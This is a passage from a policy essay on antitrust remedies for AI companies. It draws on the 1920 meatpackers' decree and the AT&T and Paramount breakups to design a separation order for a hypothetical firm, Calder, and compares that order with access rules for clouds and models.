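|---|---|---|
| 2: no interest in a stockyard | No interest in a developer of frontier models | The term "frontier model" goes out of date |
| 3: nobody may use the packers' distribution network for the banned goods | Nobody may run a frontier model on Calder's cloud | Rival labs lose a supplier |
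| 4: no dealing in the banned goods, except as supplies for the packer's own plants | No frontier models, except for Calder's own operations | Calder could slip a model into products it sells |
| 5: individual owners may hold just under half of a grocery company | Calder's founder may hold just under half of the lab | One person could run both companies |
| 10: sale plan in 90 days, with the final date left to the court | The same | Calder gains from every delay |
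| 13: buyer and packer stay tied to each other for ten years | Calder must supply the lab, and the lab must buy from Calder | The contract rebuilds the tie that the sale cut |
| 16: inspection only of a specific suspected violation | The same | Outsiders rarely see slow service or late chips |
| 17: review of sales in the previous five months | The same | Many AI partnerships are years old |

Paragraphs 2 and 4 also barred the packers from buying these businesses back. They did not mention repurchase, but they prohibited the packers from owning the businesses at any time in the future.

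### The AI Now Institute's cuts

The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology companies, proposed three ways to divide the industry in *Computational Power and AI* (2023). Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* gives four, one of which repeats an earlier idea.

| Proposal | Where it cuts | What Calder would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate clouds from chip design (2023) | Chip from cloud | Its chip unit or its cloud |
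| Separate computing hardware from its software (2023) | Inside the chip business | Control of the software that runs its chips |
| Keep cloud companies out of models (both lists) | Cloud from model | Its lab |
| Make big technology companies divest their clouds | Cloud from everything else | Its cloud |
| Keep model companies out of other AI markets | Model from applications, and perhaps from chips and clouds | Its lab, or most of the rest |
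| Stop chip designers from investing in AI developers | Chip from model | Its 10% of the rival lab |

The proposal to separate hardware from software is aimed at Nvidia, because a generation of programmers has learned to write for its chips using its CUDA software. AI Now would also accept a rule requiring CUDA to work with other companies' chips. It wants to stop cloud companies designing chips because a developer who builds around one cloud's chips may find it hard to leave. It wants to take models away from cloud companies because a company running both has a strong incentive to favour itself, which is closer to the government's reason for taking stockyards away from the packers.

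Two of the proposals would separate the same businesses at very different costs. Calder could leave the model business by selling its lab, but a company ordered to divest its cloud might lose most of its profits. Ramzanali reports that the cloud business earns 66% of Amazon's profits, but still prefers that Congress make Amazon, Microsoft and Google divest their clouds. The new cloud companies would sell computing and developer tools, and could not own the models, applications and finished software that run on them. Ramzanali adds that the sale might please shareholders, since some investors think the market undervalues a cloud business inside a conglomerate.

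Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* likewise proposes turning the clouds into independent companies, and adds a dedicated regulator. An earlier Open Markets paper, *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley 2024), was more cautious, proposing a duty to serve everyone on equal terms, with structural separation "where necessary". AI Now describes each of its proposed separations in a paragraph at most, so all the terms of an order still have to be drafted.

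### The clause that would backfire

A cloud occupies the packing plant's place in the supply chain, but it works more like the packers' branch houses and route cars, expensive shared capacity that could carry many companies' products to many customers. The packers kept that network, but paragraph 3 of the decree barred them from using it to carry anyone's groceries.

A literal version would bar Calder's cloud from serving Anthropic, OpenAI and every smaller lab. Applying the same clause to Amazon, Google and Microsoft together would do more damage than any foreclosure those companies have attempted, because Anthropic made nearly half its revenue through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026.

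Deleting the clause would also be a mistake, because it closed a loophole. Without it, a packer could have sold its cannery to a friendly owner and kept carrying only that cannery's fruit, at a special price. Calder could do the same with its former lab. A Calder separation order would therefore have to reverse paragraph 3 with an access rule that lets the cloud carry any model but requires it to offer comparable developers the same prices and service.

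### Owners, stakes and contracts

A court order normally binds only the company it names and those who act for it, which is why Greyhound could buy Armour without breaking the decree. The same gap might open as soon as Calder divests the lab. The simplest way to do this is a spin-off, in which each Calder shareholder receives shares in the new company. A founder with 40% of the votes in Calder would then have 40% of the votes in the lab, and could probably direct both.

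The government could make the founder a defendant, as it did with fifty individuals in 1920, and set an ownership limit well below half. AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power* cites a Federal Energy Regulatory Commission test under which the commission presumes that an investor with more than 10% of a regulated company's voting shares controls it. The commission may find control below 10% if the investor's own officers or directors sit on the board. A 10% limit would also leave alone most index funds, which own a few percent of nearly every large listed company.

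Future buyers are harder to bind because nobody knows who they will be. But a court could order Calder to change its charter so that any shares held by the owner of a competing lab lose their voting rights. Greyhound would have had much less reason to buy Armour if the shares had not given it control.

A test based on votes would miss the largest minority stakes in AI, because Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, "primarily from our nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic". A cloud company with a stake that valuable in one lab has a reason to treat the other labs worse, whether or not it can vote. The decree barred the packers from "any capital stock or other interest whatsoever" in a stockyard, voting or not. An order for Calder could use the same words and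 add options and convertible loans.

The sale would have to be slow. Fortune (2026) valued Google's roughly 14% of Anthropic at about $135 billion in June, more than Anthropic raised from the public in November. A forced sale of that size within ninety days would push down the share price and make it more expensive for the lab to raise money. The court placed Swift's and Armour's stockyard shares with two trustees, and a trustee could likewise hold Calder's shares and sell them over two or three years. Until the trustee finished, Calder would still gain whenever that lab did well, so the equal-terms rule would have to start at once.

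Cloud companies also acquire stakes in AI labs by supplying computing. AI Now reported in 2023 that they gave large labs deep discounts in deals that could include shares, sometimes before the lab had launched a product. Google invested in Runway, which makes creative AI tools and had until then preferred Amazon's cloud. Paragraph 2 of the decree barred the packers from accepting stockyard shares as gifts "on any pretext whatever", because they had allegedly obtained free shares by threatening to move their plants. The packers were the stockyards' customers, whereas cloud companies are the labs' suppliers, but a ban on taking shares for anything other than cash would cover both. For Calder, even a cash purchase would break the ownership ban.

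Contracts can restore the ties that a sale is meant to end. If Calder sold its lab but signed it up as an exclusive customer for ten years, the lab could not move to a cheaper cloud, and Calder would keep most of the benefit of ownership. Paragraph 13 came close to requiring such an arrangement, so that a yard would not fail when its packer left. A large cloud has thousands of other customers and does not need that protection, so the order should require Calder to supply the lab but leave the lab free to go elsewhere.

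That is expensive for Calder, which would have to keep data centres ready for a customer that might not come. A fair compromise would let the lab reserve capacity a year ahead and pay for what it reserves. Anthropic's contracts with the three largest clouds go much further, requiring minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. But as Sean notes, Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. An order could include the same condition, so that the lab pays nothing for late chips until they arrive.

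### Weights, staff and chip designs

Armour gave up a stockyard when it sold it, but a company that sells an AI model can keep a copy of the weights (the numbers that training produces). Calder could sell its lab, keep training the copy, and be back in the business within months. The order would have to give the buyer the weights, training data and code, and require Calder to delete its own copies.

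Calder's other products, such as an assistant inside its office software, may depend on the model. Calder could buy access from the lab as any other customer does, and the order might guarantee that access for two years so that the software keeps working.

The chip unit and the lab probably share a good deal of work, such as the compilers that translate a model's calculations into instructions for the chip. Calder would keep the chip designs along with the chip business, and the lab would need a lasting licence for the software and early technical details of the next chip. Other labs would be entitled to the same details at the same time, so that the lab's old tie to Calder didn't give it an information advantage.

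An order could make Calder sell its model business, but not the people who work there. A company can get much of a lab's value by hiring its leaders, as Microsoft did with Inflection. The order could also forbid Calder to rehire its researchers, but that would punish them for a dispute between their employer and the government. It would be better to let them work where they like and rely on the ban on Calder's model business, which would leave anyone it rehired with no competing model to build.

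### How to define a frontier model

The decree used broad classes such as fish and fruit, then listed examples without limiting the class to them. That worked well enough for food, though some of the examples, such as a soft drink called Vin Fiz, soon looked odd. It would work badly for AI models, because the best models and the methods for building them change every few months.

A threshold based on the computing used in training seems more exact. The EU's AI Act uses one, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But such thresholds go out of date in two ways. AI Now cites an OpenAI estimate that by 2020 a developer could match a 2012 model with 44 times less computing. At that rate, a model under the line could equal one that was far over it a few years earlier. Chips also get cheaper, so models well behind the frontier cross the line.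 A relative threshold would last longer. It could cover any model whose training used at least, say, a tenth as much computing as the largest training run of the previous two years, but a court would then need companies to disclose their training runs.

The order may not need the term. The danger is that Calder will favour its own model over those of labs that rent its computing, which it could do even if its model were only the third-best. The order could instead ban Calder from selling any general-purpose model, alone or built into another product, in competition with its cloud customers. That rule would depend on whom Calder competes with, which changes more slowly than what models can do. Somebody would still have to quickly settle disputes about what counts as general-purpose.

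### A draft order

No government has written such an order. One that addressed these problems might include the following terms, with illustrative periods and percentages.

1. Calder will file a plan within 90 days to sell its lab and applications as one business, and will complete the sale within 18 months. If it misses the deadline, a trustee will sell them. An appeal does not stop the clock unless the court says so.
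2. Calder will not develop or sell a general-purpose model in competition with its cloud customers, or own shares, options or convertible loans in a company that does. It may train models for its own operations, such as designing chips.
3. Calder will not take shares in a model developer in return for computing, discounts or credit. A trustee will sell the shares it already has within three years.
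4. No defendant may hold more than 10% of both companies or sit on both boards. Calder will change its charter so that shares carry no votes while their holder controls a model developer.
5. For five years Calder will supply the lab with computing on terms no worse than it gives other large customers. The lab may buy elsewhere and owes only for capacity it has reserved and received.
6. Calder's cloud will offer all comparable model developers the same prices, service and access to new chips.
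7. The lab takes the model's weights, data and code, and Calder deletes its copies. The lab receives a permanent licence for the software it needs to run on Calder's chips.
8. A monitor, paid by Calder and chosen by the court, will receive quarterly records of prices, waiting times and chip allocations, and may inspect them without first suspecting a violation. The monitor also rules within 60 days on whether a model falls under term 2.
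9. Employees who move keep their pay, seniority and benefits for five years. Neither company may enforce an agreement that stops them from changing employer.
10. The government may use evidence from before the order in any later case.
11. The order ends ten years after Calder completes the sale.

Term 10 would spare the government the problem it had in 1948, when a judge excluded the old evidence of collusion. A court might never impose term 9, which has more to do with fairness to employees than with competition, but Calder could agree to it in a settlement.

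The order would also leave problems like Windsurf's unsolved, because the lab would still own a coding tool and could still cut off other coding tools that use its model.

### The double-margin example

The usual economic objection to separation is that two owners take two profit margins. To see how large the loss can be, suppose people will buy Q units of an AI service at a price of P = 100 – Q, each unit uses chips and cloud capacity that cost 20, and there are no other costs.

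One owner of everything earns (100 – Q – 20) × Q, which reaches its maximum of 1,600 when it sells 40 units at 60 each.

Now suppose the computing supplier and the lab are separate, and each is a monopolist. The supplier charges the lab a price w per unit. The lab earns (100 – Q – w) × Q, so it does best by selling (100 – w)/2 units. The supplier anticipates this and maximizes its own profit, (w – 20) × (100 – w)/2, by setting w at 60. The lab then buys 20 units and sells them at 80 each. The supplier earns 800 and the lab 400, for a total of 1,200. Separation has lowered the companies' combined profit, and users pay a third more per unit and get half as many units.

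| Who supplies the computing | Lab pays per unit | Users pay | Units sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own parent | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| A separate monopolist | 60 | 80 | 20 | 1,200 |
| A separate company, with a rival that could supply at 30 | 30 | 65 | 35 | 1,575 |
| Several companies that compete down to cost | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |

The last two rows matter most for AI. If the lab can buy from another supplier at 30, its former parent cannot charge more than that, and most of the loss disappears. Full competition among suppliers removes all of the loss. Several clouds compete for the leading labs' business, so separating a cloud from a lab would probably cost users little. That is less certain for chips because Nvidia leads that market by a wide margin.

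Contracts can also remove the second margin. If the supplier charges 20 a unit plus a fixed fee, the lab has no reason to sell fewer than 40 units, and the two companies can divide the 1,600 through the fee. Minimum payments work similarly. Anthropic owes Google its minimum however much computing it uses, so extra computing adds nothing to its bill until it reaches the minimum. That gives it a strong reason to use the full amount.

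The example also assumes that the supplier can produce as much as it likes, which it cannot do in a shortage. If chips and data centres suffice for only 20 units, the single owner would sell 20 at 80, as the two monopolists would, so separation would not raise the price. A shortage is also when a cloud loses least by turning away a rival lab, so separation is most needed when it raises prices least.

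### Engineering costs

Separation would make it harder to design chips and models to fit each other. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much Google gains from this fit, so any estimate of the loss is a guess.

Some evidence suggests that the cost of separation would be modest. Park, writing on the news site Forkast, lists Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and AMD's processors among the hardware Anthropic uses, along with capacity from SpaceX and Microsoft. Anthropic owns none of those suppliers and competes with Google for the lead in models. TSMC and Nvidia are also separate companies, yet they work closely enough to produce the leading AI chips.

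There is a loss in software performance, though. According to AI Now, PyTorch, the widely used toolkit Meta created, runs on many kinds of chip but is not tuned to any of them, while Google tuned its own TensorFlow to TPUs. A lab that wants to move easily between suppliers either gives up some speed or pays engineers to tune its programs for each chip. The largest labs can afford the engineers, but small ones may not be able to.

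Common ownership does not end disputes over computing capacity either. Google had two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, and AI Now reports that Google merged them in 2023 mainly because they competed for data-centre time. Separate companies settle such disputes by contract, while a manager inside one company can change priorities within a day, which is an advantage when a training run fails.

Separation also drives away some customers who would rather buy everything in one place. The packers had this problem too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois recorded Swift's complaint in 1930 that the ban on selling fresh milk made it harder to buy milk for the butter and cheese it could still make. Dairies that sold fresh milk paid farmers more, and farmers preferred to sell their eggs and poultry to whoever would also take their milk. Judge Bailey did not lift the milk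 ban. Businesses that want a model and a cloud from one supplier might likewise leave Calder for Google. The 1920 decree bound all five of the largest packers, whereas an order against one AI company alone would partly reward its undivided competitors.

### Financing costs

Even critics of cloud companies' deals with AI labs agree with Barnett that young labs needed the money. Von Thun and Hanley write that an independent AI startup can hardly survive without large capital reserves, a special deal with a cloud company, or both. AI Now says the cost of computing was the main reason OpenAI took outside investment and DeepMind sold itself to Google. If term 3 of the Calder order had bound every cloud company from the start, Anthropic and OpenAI might have grown more slowly or not at all.

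Their successors would have some other sources of money. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) argues that the quickest profits in AI come from the growing demand for cloud services, so a cloud company has a reason to help promising labs even if it cannot own them. It could lend them money or let them pay later. Lenders also accept AI hardware as security. The cloud provider CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion in debt backed by Nvidia chips after Nvidia invested $100 million in it. But a failed lab still owes its lenders, while investors who bought shares lose their money, so a ban on owning shares would probably discourage the riskiest new labs first. An exemption for small stakes in labs below a certain size would reduce that harm.

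A lab that leaves its parent also loses protection in bad years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its payments for computing are fixed, so slower demand would squeeze its margins. Calder could have used its cloud profits to carry its lab through a slump, but after the sale the lab would face that risk alone. Von Thun and Hanley mention that Meta absorbed more than $40 billion of losses on virtual reality. They count this ability to absorb losses as a threat to smaller competitors, but it also keeps an integrated lab alive, so separation would remove both the threat and the protection.

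### What happens to the workers

The best-studied American example is the Bell telephone system, which AT&T broke up in 1984 under a consent decree. Hafiz (2022), *Rethinking Breakups*, found that the new regional companies took more than half a million employees with them. Before the split, the main union, the Communications Workers of America, had bargained for the whole system at once. It asked the judge to state in the decree that it could continue to do so. He refused, seeing "no reason whatever" why national bargaining could not continue. Most of the regional companies then insisted on bargaining locally.

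The share of telecommunications workers in a union fell from 56% in 1983 to 24% in 2001. Among customer service and sales staff it fell from 66% to 26%. The regional companies cut jobs in their unionised core, set up non-union subsidiaries for new businesses such as mobile phones, and faced new competitors without unions. The break-up cannot explain the whole decline, because the government was deregulating telephones in the same years and unions were shrinking across American industry. The union still protected its members' pay, which kept up with prices between 1983 and 1998 while non-union wages in the industry fell steeply.

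Few AI researchers belong to unions, and several companies bid for them, so splitting Calder would give them one more possible employer. Data-centre technicians and support staff have less bargaining power, and the Bell workers' experience is more relevant to them. The protections in term 9 resemble those the telephone workers received. Federal regulators required AT&T to sign an agreement under which transferred employees kept their wages and seniority for five years, had no cut in pensions or health cover, and got preference if the company rehired. The agreement also kept their union contract in force and required the subsidiaries they joined to recognise the union. The union still lost national bargaining, and much of its power as a result. A union at an AI company might therefore want the order to require Calder and the separated lab to bargain with it jointly.

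### Which cut fits the packers' logic?

The government wanted the large packers to give up their stockyards because small packers had to buy animals in yards that a competitor owned. An order for an AI company should therefore separate out any business that rivals depend on for something they cannot easily get elsewhere.

The packers' decree is a poor precedent for separating chips from clouds, because a competing cloud can buy Nvidia's chips and does not need Calder's. Separation might still help buyers. Von Thun and Hanley observe that chips the big technology companies design for themselves do little for anyone else, and an independent chip company would want to sell to every cloud. But that benefit would come from creating a competitor to Nvidia, and the packers' decree created no competitors in meat. Separation could also add a second profit margin to the price of computing.

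The packers' precedent only partly fits a separation of chips from models. Nvidia, the supplier labs would find hardest to replace, has no frontier model to favour, so separation would do little more than make it sell its stakes in labs. Google would be affected most, and it also has the most shared engineering to lose.

Separating cloud businesses from model businesses fits the packers precedent best. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing to labs that compete with their own models. AI Now found in 2023 that AI startups often chose a cloud provider partly to avoid those whose own models might outcompete them. Some preferred Oracle because it did not compete with them, though Oracle had reportedly considered building a model too.

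The three cuts overlap, however. A company that sells its lab but keeps its chips and cloud has also separated chips from models, so Google would face the engineering drawbacks of both separations. Keeping the chip unit with the lab would preserve the joint design work, but rival labs that use those chips would again depend on a competitor.

Even separating clouds from models is harder to justify than the sale of the stockyards was, because a large lab can usually find another cloud, while a small packer could rarely find another yard. The case for separating them is much stronger when computing is scarce. But an order takes years to negotiate and carry out, and the shortage might be over by the time Calder sold its lab.

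## Have other separations worked, and would access rules work better?

Other US separations have a mixed record. Splitting film studios from their cinemas seems to have raised ticket prices. Splitting AT&T's local telephone companies from its long-distance business helped lower long-distance prices, but the court order also included an access rule. An access rule alone would cost an AI company less than a forced sale and could start sooner. However, someone would have to enforce it for decades, and the Department of Agriculture largely stopped enforcing the rules Congress wrote for meatpackers in 1921.

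### Railroads and their coal

Congress first tried an access rule for the railroads. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required their charges to be reasonable and forbade discrimination among customers. But the railroads that served Pennsylvania's hard-coal fields also owned most of the mines. Such a railroad could charge everyone the same high freight rate and still undersell an independent mine, because the freight its own mines paid went back to the railroad.

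The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying goods they had produced or owned, apart from timber and their own supplies. The coal railroads looked for ways around it. After the Supreme Court's 1909 ruling on coal that belonged to a subsidiary, the Lackawanna railroad's shareholders set up a separate coal company, and the railroad sold all its coal to that company at the mine. The Court struck down that contract in 1915. In April 1920, fourteen years after the Act and two months after the packers signed their decree, the Court ordered the Reading group to separate its railroads from its coal company. It is unclear how the ban affected the price of coal.

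### Film studios and their cinemas

The Justice Department sued the eight main Hollywood companies in 1938, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1948. According to *An empirical investigation of the Paramount antitrust case* (Gil, 2010), the five largest studios had to separate making and distributing films from showing them. All eight companies had to give up block booking, the practice of selling films in packages so that a cinema had to take the weak ones to get the hits. Cinema attendance was falling, the studios struggled to sell their theatres at a reasonable price, and the last studio did not complete the separation until 1957.

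The best study of the result is Gil (2015), *Does Vertical Integration Decrease Prices?* It uses prices and revenues that the trade paper Variety printed between 1945 and 1955 for 393 theatres in 26 cities. Studio-owned theatres charged less and sold more tickets than independent ones. Their prices also rose more slowly before the studios sold them than after.

This is what we would expect from the double-margin example in the previous section. A studio that owns the cinema earns money on both the film and the ticket, so it has less reason to set a high ticket price. According to Gil, the economist Joseph Spengler had this case in mind when he first set out the argument in 1950.

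The comparison is imperfect because the studios' cinemas may have differed from independent ones in ways that affected prices, and because television arrived in the middle of the period. The second finding is harder to dismiss because it compares the same theatres before and after the sale. Ticket prices also don't measure whether independent producers and cinemas gained more room, which was part of what the government wanted. But that gain may have been small, since Columbia and Universal owned no large cinema chains and had no evident trouble getting their films into the big studios' theatres, and independents ran more than a quarter of the first-run cinemas. The government ended the decrees in August 2020 with a two-year phase-out, according to the trade news site PYMNTS.

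The film case is a warning for AI only where the separated supplier has market power, as the sole distributor of a popular film does.

### AT&T

AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone companies as well as the dominant long-distance network. A competing long-distance company needed AT&T's local lines to reach its own customers, much as a small packer needed Armour's stockyard. The government sued in 1974. Under the 1982 decree, AT&T kept its long-distance, equipment and research businesses but gave up 22 local companies, which became seven regional ones in 1984.

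The decree also required the new local companies to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms and barred them from offering long-distance service themselves. It thus contained a separation, an access rule and a line-of-business ban. Under the access rule, customers no longer had to dial extra digits to use another carrier.

*A History of Failure*, a paper from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank that opposes most break-ups, reports that long-distance rates fell by 5% to 6% in the first year while local rates rose. By the end of the 1980s, long-distance calls were much cheaper and local calls had become relatively cheaper too. Households made more calls, so they spent about as much as before. The break-up wasn't the only cause of these price changes, because regulators were also moving costs from long-distance to local bills in those years.

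### Crandall and Khan

The economist Robert Crandall reviewed the government's breakups of companies and found very little evidence that they had raised output or lowered prices. His one exception was AT&T, but he called even that breakup "a case of overkill" because he thought a simple regulatory rule would have had the same effect. American Action Forum adds that economists at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telephone regulator, made a similar argument.

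Two of the paper's main examples provide little evidence about vertical separation. The 1911 order against Standard Oil split it into 34 companies, many of which did the same work in different regions. John D. Rockefeller and the other owners kept shares in all of them, so there was little reason to expect price competition. American Tobacco was split into several cigarette makers that did not compete on price, and little changed for smokers or tobacco farmers. That case is still relevant to a company like Google because integration made the breakup harder. One department bought all of American Tobacco's leaf, and the company's factories no longer matched its original companies, so the government needed eight months of negotiation to break it up.

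Crandall's claim about AT&T is more important here, because he argues that an access rule would have been enough. The judge who approved the AT&T decree didn't think he had that option. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, a 2019 article by the legal scholar Lina Khan, opens with a passage in which he wrote that the alternative was a Bell System "restrained by neither regulation nor true competition". The FCC had been trying for years to get competitors connected to AT&T's lines. An access rule may have been simple after the breakup only because the local companies no longer had a long-distance business to protect.

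Khan, who later chaired the FTC, argues that companies which run a platform and also sell on it have a conflict of interest that they can exploit, and that US law used to deal with this by keeping the two apart. She thinks that neglecting structural remedies has done real damage and has left institutions with jobs that don't suit them. Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, lists her six justifications for separation in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025):

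- removing conflicts of interest
- stopping a company from using profits in a market it dominates to take over another
- making an industry more resilient
- protecting diversity, for instance in the media
- preventing too much concentration of power
- choosing a rule that is easy to administer

Much of the disagreement between Crandall and Khan is about what to measure. Crandall judges separations by prices and output, and by that standard the film decrees probably failed. Someone who cares about resilience or concentrated power could still defend them. But improvements in either are hard to measure, so a government could claim success for almost any separation.

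Khan's claim that separations are easy to administer fits the record poorly. The coal, film and meat separations each took more than nine years after a law, ruling or decree had apparently settled the matter. AT&T cooperated, and its separation took only two years. Separations may be easy to supervise once they are complete, but companies have been good at delaying their completion.

### What the 1921 Act added to the decree

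Congress passed the Packers and Stockyards Act in August 1921, about eighteen months after the packers signed the decree. Herrine (2025) explains in the law review article *Regulating Cutthroat Business* that the Act treated the two halves of the trade differently.

The Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921 regulated stockyards much like railroads or other utilities. Each yard had to register with the Department of Agriculture and file its charges, and the Department could challenge any it thought unjust or unreasonable. The yard had to serve everyone on reasonable and equal terms and supervise the commission men who sold livestock there.

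Packers did not have to file their prices. They came under rules of conduct that were stricter than ordinary antitrust law:

- A packer could not restrain trade, even on its own. The Sherman Act's ban on restraining trade requires an agreement between companies.
- It could not manipulate or control prices, whether or not this helped it to a monopoly.
- It could not give any person or place an undue preference.
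- It could not use unfair, unjustly discriminatory or deceptive practices, a phrase broad enough to cover most of the others.

The Secretary of Agriculture could inspect books, hold hearings and write regulations, while under the decree the Attorney General could inspect a packer's books only after describing a specific suspected violation.

Members of Congress argued over whether the country needed both the decree and a new law. Attorney General Palmer had told them that the decree made a new law unnecessary, but Representative Tincher thought the law should regulate the stockyards and said it "never did appear to me to make any difference" who owned them. Leading farm groups wanted to keep the decree as a backstop, at least until it was clear that the Act worked.

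The meat industry got both separation and access rules, so it is hard to use as evidence for either remedy. The stockyards were regulated under the Packers and Stockyards Act both before and after the packers sold them. If a small packer got fair treatment at a former Armour yard in 1935, the new owner may have had no reason to discriminate, or the Department of Agriculture may have been watching, or both. Swift and Armour told the court in 1930 that their trustees had found nothing unfair at the yards, but they had by then owned those yards under the Act for nine years, so regulation may explain that finding.

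Comparing the yards that were sold with those that were not would help to separate the effect of the sales from that of the access rule, because the Act covered all the market stockyards. If livestock sellers did no better at the sold yards, the access rule was probably responsible for most of any improvement.

### Access rules proposed for AI

The sample bill in the 2025 cloud paper is the most complete AI counterpart to the meat regime because it includes both remedies. It would cover companies of any size that rent out computing power or a platform for building software. Twelve months after the bill became law, these companies could no longer own a business that develops or sells AI models, AI applications or finished software, except for AI they use only to run their own operations. They also could not share directors or staff with such a business.

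The bill's definitions would close the gap that let Greyhound buy Armour. Anyone who owns or controls a cloud provider counts as a cloud provider, so a model developer that bought a cloud would have to give up its models. The bill is looser about minority stakes. A stake of 25% or more in a company's shares, profits or assets always counts. A smaller stake counts only if it gives the holder access to sensitive information or the ability to affect the company's strategy. Google and Amazon could argue that their non-voting shares in Anthropic give them neither.

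The neutrality part of the same bill does cover any customer the cloud has invested in. A cloud could not discriminate among similar customers in access, price or quality, or favour its affiliates when capacity is short. The bill also bans discounts for committed spending, free credits for new customers and fees for moving data out. Small labs would then pay the same rates as Anthropic. But clouds build data centres partly because customers make long commitments, and customers would have less reason to make them. Credits are also one way young companies get their first computing.

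*AI Neutrality* extends the same idea from clouds to models. Its sample text would allow a model developer to sell faster or slower service at different prices, as long as similar customers got the same offer. The developer could not charge customers for switching to another model, or use private information from an application to build a competing application. It could still act against fraud and security threats and refuse service to foreign adversaries.

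| Proposal | Who must obey | Main duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample cloud bill | Every company that rents out computing or a software platform | Equal access, price and quality for similar customers, plus separation from models and applications | FTC, Justice Department, state attorneys general, and injured customers, who could recover three times their losses |
| *AI Neutrality* | Every company that offers a foundation model (a general model that others build on) | No unreasonable discrimination among similar customers, including the developer's own products | Left open: the FTC, the FCC or another agency, possibly with states and private plaintiffs |
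| Ramzanali and Wheeler | Model developers, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | No unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality, and no cutting off a customer because it competes elsewhere | Not specified; Congress or state legislatures would pass the rule |

*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) makes the proposal in the last row. Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted its 2015 net neutrality rule, which required internet providers to treat lawful traffic equally. Ramzanali and Wheeler accept that a model developer may build its own applications, and object only when it uses the model to hinder others. They also note that the European Commission recently decided against extending its Digital Markets Act to generative AI. The act already bans many kinds of self-favouring by large platforms.

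The hard terms to apply in all these texts are "similarly situated" and "unjust". Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, which had five days' notice, and it probably would have. But Anthropic said at the time that it was saving capacity for customers who would stay, and it could have argued that a startup about to join OpenAI was not similarly situated to one staying independent. Some of Windsurf's users were already moving to other tools that week, so an access rule would have helped Windsurf only if a regulator or judge could have ruled within days.

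### How the two remedies compare

Separation removes an owner's reason to hurt rivals, while an access rule relies on penalties to outweigh it. Suppose Calder, the imaginary company from the previous section, could gain $12 million by quietly giving a rival lab slow service that costs the lab $20 million. If the worst outcome is an order to stop, Calder keeps its gain and the rule doesn't deter it. If the lab can recover three times its loss, Calder risks $60 million, so cheating is unprofitable if the chance of getting caught and losing in court is above 20%. With ordinary damages of $20 million, that chance would have to exceed 60%.

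Calder could also charge equal prices and still use the coal railroads' tactic. Suppose a unit of computing costs Calder $20 and it charges every lab, including its own, $60. Each lab needs one unit to provide a service and has no other costs.

| | Price to users | Lab's own result | Result for the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder's lab | $55 | –$5 | +$35 |
| An independent lab | $55 | –$5 | –$5 |

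Calder treats the labs identically, but only the independent one can go bankrupt. A rule against discrimination would not prevent this. A regulator would also need the power to decide whether $60 is a reasonable price. The Department of Agriculture had that power over stockyard charges, but the proposals for AI cover it in much less detail. A cloud facing real competition couldn't charge $60 for long, so this pricing is mainly a danger when computing is scarce.

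Violations of an access rule are hard to detect. A lab whose jobs are waiting can't tell whether the data centre is full or the provider has moved them down the queue. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, an FTC inquiry found that one large cloud provider had given a startup lower priority for its best chips so that it could serve a big lab that was its partner. The sample bills require companies to publish their prices and service policies. This would help detect violations on price, but a published policy doesn't show who actually got the chips. Ownership is easier to check, even though many ties between AI companies are poorly disclosed.

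An access rule takes more work to supervise than a separation because the work never ends, but a separation needs supervision too. *Breaking Up Big Tech*, Usman's 2022 study of what the AT&T case means for technology companies, discusses the monitoring that separated businesses need afterwards, the contracts between them and the settling of their disputes. Judge Harold Greene spent more than a decade ruling on what the former AT&T companies could do under the decree, until Congress replaced it in 1996.

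An access rule is clearly more efficient than separation, because the owner keeps the single margin that seems to have held down cinema prices and can go on designing its chips and models together. A very strict rule would reduce that advantage. If Google had to give every lab the details of a new TPU on the day its Gemini team got them, it would have less reason to let its TPU and Gemini teams work closely together.

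Usman raises another drawback of splitting technology companies. Many of them fund free products with advertising, and users may have to pay for a product that loses that income. A Gemini lab cut off from Google's advertising income would have to decide whether to charge for its free chatbot.

The efficiency argument against separation was weaker in meatpacking. Herrine cites a 1989 review by the legal scholar Peter Carstensen, who concluded from the best data for the period that the big packers were no more efficient than their rivals and often less so. Breaking up such companies does the public little harm, but the same may not be true of Google.

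An access rule looks like the better first step for clouds. The large labs already have several suppliers, a split could reduce efficiency, and a rule could take effect while a sale was still in the courts. This judgement assumes that the regulator keeps working.

### How the rules for packers lapsed

In the first years after 1921, the Department of Agriculture supervised the stockyards closely and brought many cases against packers, over practices such as boycotts and deliberate delays in payment. It seems to have kept enforcing the Act's stockyard provisions for as long as the yards mattered. Herrine describes enforcement against packers as uneven, with late payment the main kind of case and in some periods the only one.

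The Department's one ambitious period of enforcement came in the 1960s, under Secretary Orville Freeman. It pursued packers for selling below cost, refusing to deal and dividing markets, and it won some cases and lost others. In 1962 a federal appeals court ruled that Swift's arrangement to share purchases of certain hogs from one region was unlawful. The government had alleged similar conduct in 1920, and the decree's general ban on combinations had done little to stop it. An access regime with an active enforcer could reach conduct that the separation did not.

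Freeman's successors in the 1970s mostly went back to payment cases, and by the 1990s the Department had largely given up trying to limit the packers' power. The scholar Erika Douglas argues that it abandoned the antitrust parts of the Act after only a few years. Herrine thinks this goes too far because she counted only reported federal court cases, which left out settlements and the Department's own proceedings. On either account, the Department barely enforced the Act's rules for packers while the industry consolidated again.

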